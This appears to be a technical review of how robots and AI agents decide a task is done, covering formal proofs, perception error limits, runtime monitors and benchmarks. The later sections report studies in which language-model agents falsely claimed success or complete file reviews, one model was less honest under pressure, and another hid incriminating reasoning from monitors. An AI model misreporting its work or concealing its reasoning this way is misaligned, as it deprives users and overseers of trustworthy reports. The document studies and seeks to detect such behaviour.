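Martins and colleagues acknowledge that the older logic could handle this example if the engineer made altₐ an ordinary variable and let it take any value the altimeter might show. They argue that this becomes error-prone with more complicated controllers. For example, if a pilot might descend gently when it is merely possible that the aeroplane is high enough, the engineer would have to change −ε to +ε in that test but not in the others. The translation also fails for proofs that something happens in at least one run. But the older logic is probably enough for a satellite that compares one reading with one threshold.

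The satellite also needs a proof that its control system keeps it in place. Suppose that it can drift only along a line, that it steers back at 0.05 metres per second for each metre of measured distance, and that outside forces push it away at up to 0.1 metres per second. At a true distance of 10 metres it measures at least 8, so it steers back at 0.4 metres per second or more and moves inwards at 0.3 or more. It can therefore never cross the 10-metre boundary from the inside. Showing this only requires checking which way the satellite moves at the boundary, not solving the equation of motion. A real satellite has momentum, so the proof would have to include its speed as well as its distance, and allow for old readings.

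### When errors have no hard limit

Few sensors have a strict maximum error. If the satellite's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a reading is more than 2 metres too low about 2.3 percent of the time. Allowing for an error of 3 metres instead of 2 reduces the chance of exceeding the allowance to about 0.1 percent, but it also lowers the threshold from 6 metres to 5. The guarantee is then a probability, which several methods can calculate for an agent's whole program.

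A belief program is a program whose tests refer to how probable the agent thinks something is. The coffee-seeking robot described earlier runs one, and stops once it is certain it has reached the coffee. Liu and Lakemeyer calculate the chance that this happens within two steps, one attempted move and one use of the sensor. The chance is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, because the robot must move successfully and then get a false reading.

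The robot is wrong in every one of those runs. An engineer who saw only the result might try to raise the 5 percent, which is the rate of premature conclusions. The model includes the robot's true position, but the language for stating properties refers only to the robot's beliefs. An engineer can use it to state "the robot becomes certain that it has arrived" but not "the robot becomes certain and has arrived".

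Liu and Lakemeyer also prove that no algorithm can check every belief program against every property that their language can express. They show that such an algorithm would also solve a problem about simple probabilistic machines that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. Restricting the programs helps surprisingly little:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| What an action does never depends on the current state | No |
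| The probabilities of an action's outcomes never depend on the current state, and its effects depend on it only in a limited way | No |
| Neither the effects nor the probabilities depend on the current state | Unknown |
| No restriction on the program, but the property has a limit on the number of steps | Yes |

The last row is the useful one because an engineer can calculate how likely the robot is to become certain within 50 steps, but can't always calculate how likely it is to become certain eventually. Most real missions have a deadline, so this limitation matters little, though a long deadline can make the calculation too slow.

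*Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) adds probabilities to BDI agents. The agent keeps two numbers for each belief, the evidence for it and the evidence against it, and holds the belief if the first is larger. A tool called CAN-verify computes every state the agent's program can reach and passes these states to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

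In their main example, a robotic submarine has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and send a report. It can do each part at a shallow, medium or deep level. Before the first scan, it has 3 units of evidence against having found the pipeline and none in favour:

| Level of scan | Chance of a positive result | Evidence after a positive result | Does it believe it has found the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
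| Shallow | 40 percent | 3 for, 3 against | No |
| Medium | 60 percent | 4 for, 3 against | Yes |
| Deep | 90 percent | 5 for, 3 against | Yes |

PRISM calculated that the probability of mission success lies between 0 and 0.81, depending on which levels the submarine chooses. The 0 comes from scanning at the shallow level, where, with these numbers, the mission fails even if the scan is positive, because the new evidence only cancels out the old. The paper suggests that the submarine could miss the pipeline there, but that would not explain failure after a positive scan. An engineer could easily overlook this cancellation when choosing the numbers.

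The best strategy is to scan deep, where the camera sees well, and survey at the shallow level, where seaweed is less likely to foul the thruster. Each step has a 90 percent chance of going well, so the probability of success is 0.81. But the program counts the mission as a success once the submarine has tried to send its report. The highest probability that the submarine believes it has found the pipeline, has a working thruster and has sent the report is 0.73. So with the best strategy, one in ten "successful" missions ends without the submarine believing it has sent the report.

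The 0.73 is only the probability that the submarine will hold certain beliefs. The model includes the chance that a scan strengthens its belief in a pipeline, but not the pipeline itself. If the camera sometimes mistakes a ridge of rock for a pipe, the submarine's real chance of success is lower. To calculate how much lower, an engineer would have to add the pipeline's true position and the camera's error rates to the model.

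The submarine model has 211 states. CAN-verify took 170 seconds to build it, and PRISM took less than a second to check the property. When Archibald and colleagues increased the number of patches of land a surveillance drone had to inspect, the time to build the model grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours.

### When a neural network does the seeing

Many robots now use a neural network to estimate distances from camera images. No manufacturer can state the maximum error of such a network, which may work well in sunshine and badly in fog. Researchers therefore try to estimate an error limit from data.

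A perception contract is a limit of this kind that can vary from place to place. For each true state of the vehicle, it lists the outputs that the network is allowed to give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and all the weather that the contract covers, the network's output is on the list.
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any output on the list, the vehicle stays safe.

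The vehicle can't directly observe its true state while driving, so it uses the contract to work backwards from the network's output to every state that could have produced it, much as Mason's predicate collects every place where a robot could be. It then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the real one. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the network conforms to the contract and any control command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less dangerous state.

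An agent could apply Mason's stopping test to the same set and conclude success only if the whole set is inside the goal. If the error limit is the same everywhere and the reading is fresh, this test is the same as the margin rule.

Miao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them bad. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information, but in only 9, all in clear weather, when it relied on the neural networks. The correction made another 33 safe and added an average of 2.8 percent to the driving time.

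In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was at times missing from the set that the car had computed, so the theorem didn't apply. Miao and colleagues had learned that set from 5,000 examples, and it included the true state for 91.2 percent of new data. But a car depends on many outputs in a row. If the set had an independent 91.2 percent chance of including the true state each time, the chance that it would do so eight times in a row would be 48 percent. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, perhaps because it steered the car into situations that were rare in the training data.

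*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), on landing aircraft by camera, allows for imperfect conformance, since real networks are unlikely to conform perfectly. Its algorithm calculates how many samples an engineer needs to estimate the conformance rate to a chosen accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, an engineer would need about 23,000 independent samples to be 99 percent confident that the true rate is no more than 1 percentage point below the measured one.

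*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's route and controller together, accounting for where perception is poor. In a test with a small racing car, it was safe in every run, while an earlier method was safe in 93 percent. In another test, the robot detoured through an area where its perception was more accurate and ended up less uncertain of its position. The same tactic could help an agent that can't tell whether it has arrived. The method's safety guarantee requires a "valid overbound" on the perception error, meaning a limit that the real error never exceeds.

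### What 95 percent means

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain an error limit with a stated probability. In its simplest form, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the system many times, say 1,500, with equipment that records the true state.
2. Write down the largest perception error in each run.
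3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 1,426th as the limit.

If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so that error stays within the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent. The limit covers the whole run, so there is no need to combine the risks of separate readings. A program then calculates every state the system could reach with errors within the limit. If all the possible final states are inside the goal, a new run will end in the goal with a probability of at least 95 percent.

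Geng and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a steep hill and judges its position from blurred images. The network's errors depended heavily on where the car was, so the researchers gave each stretch of road its own error limit. With seven stretches, 95.2 percent of 2,000 test runs stayed within the limits. The ranges of possible positions were about a fifth narrower in total than with an older method that sets a limit for each moment in time. But the calculation took 256 hours, compared with about 48 for the older method, even though the car was described by only a position and a speed.

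The network had learned from sharp images, and the test used blurred ones to check whether the method could cope with the change. The method coped because the calibration runs were blurred too. If the images became blurred only after calibration, the 95 percent figure would no longer hold. Changing the controller can also invalidate the figure, since the car may then spend its time in different places.

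Suppose that one run in ten takes place in fog and that no calibration run did. In the worst case, the limit fails in all the foggy runs, and the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. This calculation requires knowing how common fog is, so it cannot be done for conditions that nobody thought of.

Even when the 95 percent guarantee holds, it covers all runs, not specifically those in which the robot concludes that it has succeeded. Suppose the robot concludes success in 200 of 1,000 runs. The guarantee allows the error to exceed its limit in 50 of the 1,000, and all 50 could be among the 200, because an error that makes the goal look closer also makes the robot more likely to stop. Up to a quarter of its conclusions could then be false. An engineer who cares about the conclusions should therefore also measure how often they are false.

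### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule | The goal is met whenever the agent believes it is | Limits on error, drift and the age of readings | A stricter test, so more missed completions |
| d4L | The stated property holds in every run of the model | The same kinds of limit, and correct equations of motion | Somebody has to write the model and construct the proof |
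| Belief programs | The probability that the agent forms a belief within a set number of steps | Correct probabilities for actions and sensors | No general method without a limit on steps |
| CAN-verify with PRISM | The highest and lowest probability that the agent forms a belief | Correct probabilities for how actions change beliefs | Exponential growth in the number of states |
| Perception contracts | The vehicle stays safe in every run | The network always conforms | Data from all the conditions in which the vehicle will operate |
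| Limits from calibration runs | At least 95 percent of runs stay within the calculated states | New runs resemble the calibration runs | Many recorded runs and possibly days of computing |

The margin rule supplies the missing premise, and it is the obvious place to start for a satellite with a well-understood distance sensor. The two methods for belief programs and BDI agents do not supply it, because their results concern only what the agent believes. They are more useful for comparing designs, for example to find which depth suits the submarine.

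A full proof for the satellite would combine several methods. Once the printed program was changed, model checking would show that the agent believes it is in position only while it has a "close" percept less than 4 seconds old. The function `comp_distance` would produce that percept only for readings of 6 metres or less, so by the margin rule the satellite would be within 10 metres. The speed limit of 0.5 metres per second would come from a proof about the control system, and the sensor error of 2 metres from the sensor's specification or from calibration runs.

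If the 2-metre figure came from calibration runs, the whole result would hold with at most 95 percent probability, however rigorous the other steps were. The engineers would also need to record the conditions of those runs, such as the angle of the sun, so the operators know when the 2-metre figure no longer applies.

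## How well do agents built on language models judge when they are done?

The proofs about the satellite all concern a particular line of its program, the one that adds the belief "in position". An agent built on a language model has no such line. A language model is a neural network that developers have trained to produce text, and an ordinary program turns it into an agent by running a loop:

1. The program sends the model its instructions and a record of what the agent has done so far.
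2. The model writes the next action, such as a command to open a file.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final report instead of another action, or until it reaches a limit on steps.

An agent built on a language model has no step that compares its goal with a list of beliefs, so the only signs that it has concluded it is done are its decision to stop and its report. A false success is a report that a task is complete when the recorded state of the environment shows that it is not. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false successes make up 75.8 percent of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

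A false success can come about in several ways:

- False belief: the agent takes the task to be done, for example because it misread an image.
- No belief: the agent writes that the task is done because reports usually end that way, without having worked out whether it is.
- Misreporting: the agent has worked out that the task is unfinished and reports the opposite.

Researchers have to infer from experiments which of these has happened.

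### Doing a task and recognising that it is done

VIGIL, a test by Chen and colleagues, has 1,000 episodes set in simulated houses and divided equally among eight kinds of task. In the shortest, the agent has five steps to point at an object in view, or to report whether something is open or closed, on or off. In the longest, it has 40 steps to deal with an obstacle and then act on an object. The agent can move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or report. It receives only the current camera image and a text record of its last 20 turns, with no signal that an action has worked.

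The report contains one of eight labels, such as "success", "fail" or "closed". The score W is the share of episodes that end with the goal met, and B is the share in which the agent has also reported correctly. The difference W − B is therefore the share in which the agent met the goal but gave a wrong report or none. These are the counts for four of the 20 models in the comparison:

| Model | Reached the goal (W) | Reached it and reported correctly (B) | Reached it but never reported | Falsely reported success |
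|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL both reached the goal in about 40 percent of episodes, but their B scores differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL often failed to stop after reaching a goal, and mostly kept moving around the house instead. When the models did correctly report reaching the goal, they did so fewer than two steps later on average, so a longer time limit probably wouldn't have helped InternVL much.

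By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, ended with a report in 92 percent of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal, and it claimed success in most of those reports.

B doesn't show how far to trust a report of success, because an agent that fails gets no credit whether it reports failure or success. A better guide is the share of an agent's success reports that were true. On the tasks that don't ask for a state such as "closed", this share comes to about 68 percent for InternVL, 67 percent for Gemini, 43 percent for Doubao and 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. InternVL's B score is less than half of Doubao's, but a user has more reason to believe its reports of success.

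Training an agent only to raise B could make this worse. Chen and colleagues calculated that if InternVL ended every episode by reporting "success", its B would rise from 17.4 to 29.1 percent, but it would also falsely report success in every episode where it had not reached the goal.

Agents made mistakes even when they only had to look at an object and report its state. In one episode, the object was a closed microwave. Gemini and GPT-5.4 reported its state correctly, but Doubao reported that it was open. Across such tasks, GPT-5.4 had the object in view at the end of 92.8 percent of episodes but reported its state correctly in only 72.0 percent. These wrong answers look like false beliefs, since "open" is no more convenient an answer than "closed".

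False reports of success are harder to interpret, because reporting success is also a convenient way to end an episode. In 65 to 88 percent of them, the agent had made zero progress, meaning it was no closer to the target and had changed nothing relevant to the task. By contrast, the robots that stopped slightly too far from a chair had nearly succeeded.

### Telling the agent when an action fails

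An agent might fail to report correctly because it wasted steps walking into furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Neither signal indicated whether the agent had achieved the goal. The table shows the changes in percentage points for four of the ten models. "False reports" includes wrong answers about an object's state.

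| Model | W | B | False reports | Episodes with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Four models, including Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B, gained 12 to 13 points in B. They already tended to report correctly when they reached a goal, so reaching more goals led to more correct reports. The other six gained at most 3 points. InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it still failed to report in about two thirds of episodes.

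Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false success reports fell by 23 points once it had signals about failed actions, so it probably made some of those reports because it didn't know that an action had failed. If it had reported success out of a fixed habit, the signals would not have changed its reports. However, the signals may simply have given the model something else to try, and few of the false reports turned into correct reports of success.

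### Claims that the agent's own record contradicts

A household agent in VIGIL may report falsely because it lacks evidence, but the agents tested in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had a record of their own work. They had to review a set of files, write a short brief and state what they had covered. The five tasks included a security audit of 100 program files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a planning exercise with 519 documents. Nothing obstructed the work, and each proprietary model could process any of the file sets at once.

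The researchers measured the work and the report separately:

1. They listed the lines of text that appeared in only one file.
2. They counted a file as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the results of the agent's commands. An agent that read one such line and skipped the rest still got credit for the whole file.
3. If any file remained unread, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of unread files and classified the report.

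The models tested were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 (luna, terra and sol), Grok-4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | |
| It left files unread and disclosed this | 152 | 19.6 percent |
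| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5 percent |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8 percent |

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report of an incomplete review misleading if it says the review was complete or doesn't mention that files were left unread. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

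This range includes both explicit claims of a complete review and reports that leave out the gap, a difference that matters for judging what an agent believed. A claim to have read every file contradicts the agent's record, but leaving out the gap need not. All of Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit claims. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but in another 66 percent it didn't mention the gap.

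Some of the claims were far from the truth. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payment service. That was true, but the agent had read from only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what it contains.

The researchers had planted defects for the agents to find. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that read something from every file.

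The exact rates don't apply to other work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The classification seems dependable. Opus 4.8 judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of the runs.

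### Models released since

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, are less likely than their predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. An automatic classifier searched training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1.

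These rates are much lower than those in the file reviews, even for the same model. Anthropic gives a rate of 0.20 percent for Fable 5 over all its training tasks, but Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Part of the gap must come from the methods, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases and covers many kinds of task, while the file reviews were meant to make thorough work tedious. A model can therefore have a low average rate over training and still have a high rate on long reviews.

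The website Digital Applied (2026) reports another result second-hand, from Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8.

A model that makes fewer false claims of completion can still be less honest in other ways. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

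OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This category covers much more than false reports of completion, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well Astra reports on its work.

### Does a false report reflect a false belief?

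Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that losing count is not the usual cause of false claims. If it were, they should be most common when only a few files are missing, because an agent could easily lose count after reading 235 of 240 files. Sonnet 5 also reported reading 240 proofs after opening one, which losing count can't explain.

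The agent might also never check. A file that the agent hasn't opened leaves no entry in its record, just as a person whom the search robot's sensor missed leaves no percept. To notice the gap, the agent has to compare the list of files with those it has opened. A BDI agent could do this with a belief rule like the one for "area empty", but nothing in a language model's loop requires the comparison. This may help explain why Fable 5 did much better at summarising failed coding sessions than at reporting incomplete reviews, since a failed test leaves an error message in the record.

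An agent that delegates part of its work to other agents may believe their reports. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 81 to 94 percent. Some of these agents may have honestly passed on a helper's false claim, as the lifting robot does with the search robot's message. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that worked alone still explicitly claimed a complete review in 61 percent of their incomplete runs.

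An agent can also form a false belief about text that it has read. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some of its reports, the model restated the step correctly, without noting the change, and then approved it. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text it was given.

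Changing the instructions gives better evidence of misreporting, because an instruction to be honest contains no information about whether the task is done. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave small open models tasks that they couldn't complete as required, for example because a file was unreadable. They then measured how often the final report falsely claimed or implied completion:

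| Instruction | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task and don't give up easily | 80.9 percent | 57.9 percent |
| Neutral | 73.6 percent | 57.9 percent |
| Report any failures and limitations | 33.1 percent | 37.7 percent |

Asking Qwen to be honest cut its rate of incorrect reports by more than half, so in many of these runs the model had what it needed to report correctly. It may have misreported what it believed, or it may have had no belief about whether it was done until the instruction prompted it to check its record.

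In VIGIL, similar instructions made little difference. The standard version warned agents not to report success just because a scene looked right. When Chen and colleagues removed this warning for 20 sets of open models and settings, B changed by at most 4.8 points. One plausible reason is that the household agents, unlike the agents with unreadable files, had no signal of failure to report. The two studies used different models and wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

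Xu and colleagues also trained a simple statistical test, called a probe, to predict false reports from a model's internal activity. Given one run that ended in a false report and one that didn't, the probe rated the first as riskier 91 to 93 percent of the time. The estimated risk was already higher before the model wrote its report.

The probe may partly be detecting the obstacles in the tasks, so its results don't establish that the models knew they had failed. Every false report in the data came from a task with an obstacle, while many of the truthful reports came from tasks without one. Xu and colleagues don't infer any intention to deceive from their results.

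Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it hasn't opened most of the files and then reports a complete review, the obvious explanation is that it misreported its work. This evidence may be getting weaker, since OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there.

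A more direct experiment would have the program add a list of unread files to the record just before the agent writes its report. If false claims then largely disappeared, most of them had probably come from agents that hadn't checked or had lost track. An agent that still claimed to have read everything would be contradicting the list it had just received, which would be much stronger evidence of misreporting.

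## How can a conclusion of success be checked while the agent is running?

A program could check an agent's work during the run by giving it a list of its unread files just before the final report. Robots can have similar checks. A monitor is a separate program that watches an agent's percepts and actions and warns when they break a rule. The rule can be an assumption that a proof about the agent depends on.

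### From an assumption to an alarm

Engineers make such assumptions partly because a model checker would otherwise have too many cases to try. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, checked a program for a simulated Mars rover on patrol. When they allowed any combination of percepts at any time, the model checker AJPF ran out of memory. With nine assumptions about the percepts, it finished in 51 seconds.

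Those assumptions may not hold on Mars, so Ferrando and colleagues use the same written list twice. It generates the stand-in for the outside world that AJPF needs, and it also generates the monitor for the real run. One assumption on the list is that whenever the rover commands its camera mast to open, it then comes to believe that the mast is open. The researchers made the mast fail in the simulator to see what the monitor would do:

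1. The rover commands the mast to open. Among the events that this rule covers, the only one it now allows is the belief that the mast is open.
2. The mast stays shut, so the belief never arrives.
3. The rover commands its wheels to turn.
4. The monitor rejects the wheel command and raises an alarm, which gives the event it received and the one it expected.

The rover's own program would not have detected the failure. None of its printed plans depends on the belief that the mast is open, so the rover would have continued its patrol with the camera mast down.

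The monitor raised the alarm only when the rover did something else. It reacts to events and has no clock, so it would have raised no alarm if opening the mast had been the rover's last action. This is a serious gap in checking a conclusion of success, which often follows the last action. A time limit would close the gap. So would treating the agent's declaration of success as an event, which the monitor would reject if the expected belief hadn't arrived.

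Monitoring adds little overhead. The rover's monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds per event, and neither its response time nor its memory use grew as the run went on.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the agent may still have achieved its goal. The monitor can also miss a failure, because it receives its events from the same abstraction engine as the agent. If a faulty sensor wrongly reported that the mast was open, the monitor would receive the expected belief and raise no alarm.

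### What the agent can do after an alarm

Dennis lists three responses to a violation: record it for later analysis, hand control to a human, or enter a fail-safe mode. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) suggests that if the alarm comes during testing, developers can also correct the assumption and repeat the proof. An agent that has already concluded that it succeeded should at least withdraw that conclusion until it has new evidence.

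The response to a warning has to be fast enough to help. In one version of the cruise-control program, the proof assumed that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. Ferrando and colleagues could cause a crash in a simulator by breaking that assumption. The monitor recorded the violation as it happened, but nothing in the program used the warning to slow the car.

Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, use monitors to detect what they call a silent mission failure, in which the user wrongly believes that a robot has achieved its goal. Their drones follow plans that come with a guarantee of the form

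assumptions hold → goal achieved

If an assumption fails, this formula is true whether or not the drone achieves the goal, so the user can't tell from the plan's correctness whether the drone achieved it.

One of their drones photographs an area to find a target, and its plan assumes that each photo covers the whole zone. A photo can take several seconds, so the monitor checks throughout that time that the drone stays near its assigned point and tilts by less than about 3 degrees. If the drone fails either condition, the monitor logs the fault, and the user knows not to treat that zone as searched. However, the printed check requires only that the drone's altitude be above zero, so a drone that flew too low to photograph the whole zone would pass.

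A monitor can also act before the failure. In a simulated patrol of three places, Gorostiaga and colleagues had the monitor predict the aircraft's path from its position, the wind and its remaining route:

| Prediction | Response |
|---|---|
| The aircraft will reach the zone but pass far from its centre | Try again at once |
| The aircraft will miss the zone completely | Skip it and go to the next one |
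| The aircraft will drift too far from its intended location | Abort the mission and land |

The researchers gradually increased the wind. On the second trip from A to B, the predicted miss rose above 100 metres, and the system recalculated the route until it found one that would work. When the wind later became too strong, the aircraft returned to its launch point. Skipping a zone is sensible, but it leaves the patrol incomplete, so the final report should list the skipped zone.

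### Why the evidence has to be independent

A check adds little if it repeats the agent's own inference. If the rover believes that the mast is open because it sent the command, asking it to think again will probably produce the same answer. Better evidence comes from something that could have turned out differently:

| Check | Example | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
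| Read the state back after acting | The rover reads a position sensor on its mast | The mast jammed | The sensor is stuck on "open" |
| Use a second sensor of another kind | A camera on the rover's body photographs the mast | The position sensor is stuck | The image software mistakes a half-open mast for an open one |
| Consult an external record | A program looks up a booking in the airline's database | The agent reports a cancellation that never happened | The agent cancelled the wrong booking, and the program checks only that the cancellation exists |

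For robots, the second check is often a success detector, a program that judges from images whether the robot has finished. Its value depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the robot. The drone described earlier that stopped too far from its target met the success criterion in only 42 percent of the runs it chose to end. Suppose a detector accepts 90 percent of the real successes and rejects 90 percent of the false ones. Out of 100 runs that the drone ends, the detector accepts about 38 real successes and 6 false ones, so 87 percent of the runs it accepts are real successes. If it instead accepts half of the false successes because it makes the same mistakes as the drone, it accepts 29 of them, and the figure falls to 57 percent.

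An engineer should measure the detector's error rate on runs in which the robot has already concluded that it succeeded, because these include the images that misled it. The error rate on ordinary images may be much lower. Tests from 2026 suggest that false conclusions of success are common. In the *StopWatch* experiments, for example, the agent often stopped because it wrongly judged that its goal was in view. Showing the same image to the same model again would probably not have corrected many of these errors. Chauhan and colleagues require a search robot to detect its target from at least two positions. This is better than rechecking the same image because the second position provides a new one, though the detector stays the same.

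### How often agents falsely report success

When an agent works with software, an external record often already exists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani, uses such records to find false successes in two sets of tests.

In tau2-bench, the agent works for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. It talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to make changes such as refunds. A run succeeds if the final state of the environment matches what the task required. Advani analysed 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these runs, 1,730 failed.

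A program sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. It counted wording such as "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of success, and wording such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" as an admission that the task was unfinished. It labeled a failure a false success if the message contained only claims of success, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous otherwise.

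| | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes among failures | 45 percent | 47–48 percent | 3 percent |
| Honest failures | 38 percent | 28 percent | 79 percent |
| Ambiguous | 17 percent | 24 percent | 18 percent |

These figures are shares of the failures, but a customer wants to know what share of claims of success are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of the claims were false overall, 11 to 12 percent for the airline and the shop, and 0.4 percent for the telecoms company.

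Set phrases are a crude way to classify messages. If the agent makes only one of two required changes, the run fails, and a message that correctly reports that one change would count as a false success. To check the labels, a person read 200 of the failed runs, half with each of the two main labels, and agreed with the program on 91.5 percent, so the labels seem good enough for the overall rates.

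False successes made up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures but 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to explain why a change should have worked without checking whether it had. More reasoning of this kind doesn't provide independent evidence that the change worked.

AppWorld's agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so no set phrases are needed to identify their claims. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", since the other two write "success" whenever they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status from the two remaining designs, 1,425 were marked "success" by the agent. These designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs in total, so about 71 percent of their success claims were false. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so this figure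 is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Did the customer's check cause the low rate?

The 3 percent figure for telecoms is the most interesting for designing a check. There, the simulated customer can independently check the state and find, for instance, that a phone still doesn't work, so the agent can't easily end the conversation by announcing a repair that has failed.

The result fits the idea that an independent check reduces false success, but doesn't establish it. The 3 percent amounts to 15 runs from a single kind of task, and telecoms differs from the other two in more than the customer's role. Telecoms runs failed only half as often (11 percent against 22), perhaps because customers' objections led agents to correct their mistakes, or because the tasks were easier. Telecoms agents might also be more likely to hand a difficult repair to a human, which counts as an honest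 failure.

Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. A direct test would be to run the same telecoms tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with one who can't.

### Spotting a false success from the transcript

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges and scored each by the probability that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the closing message. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help (0.63).

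The judges seem to have relied on how the agent described its work. They rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended with a confident message than when it admitted failure. All five judges are old models, so newer ones may do better.

A much simpler program scored 0.83. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them indicate a false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

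Suppose that 1,000 runs end with a claim of success and 70 of the claims are false. If a company's staff review the 100 runs that the program rates most suspicious, they will find about 50 of the false claims. About 20 will remain among the other 900, so about 2 percent of the unreviewed claims will be false, compared with 7 percent of all the claims. About half of the reviews will be unnecessary because the claims were true.

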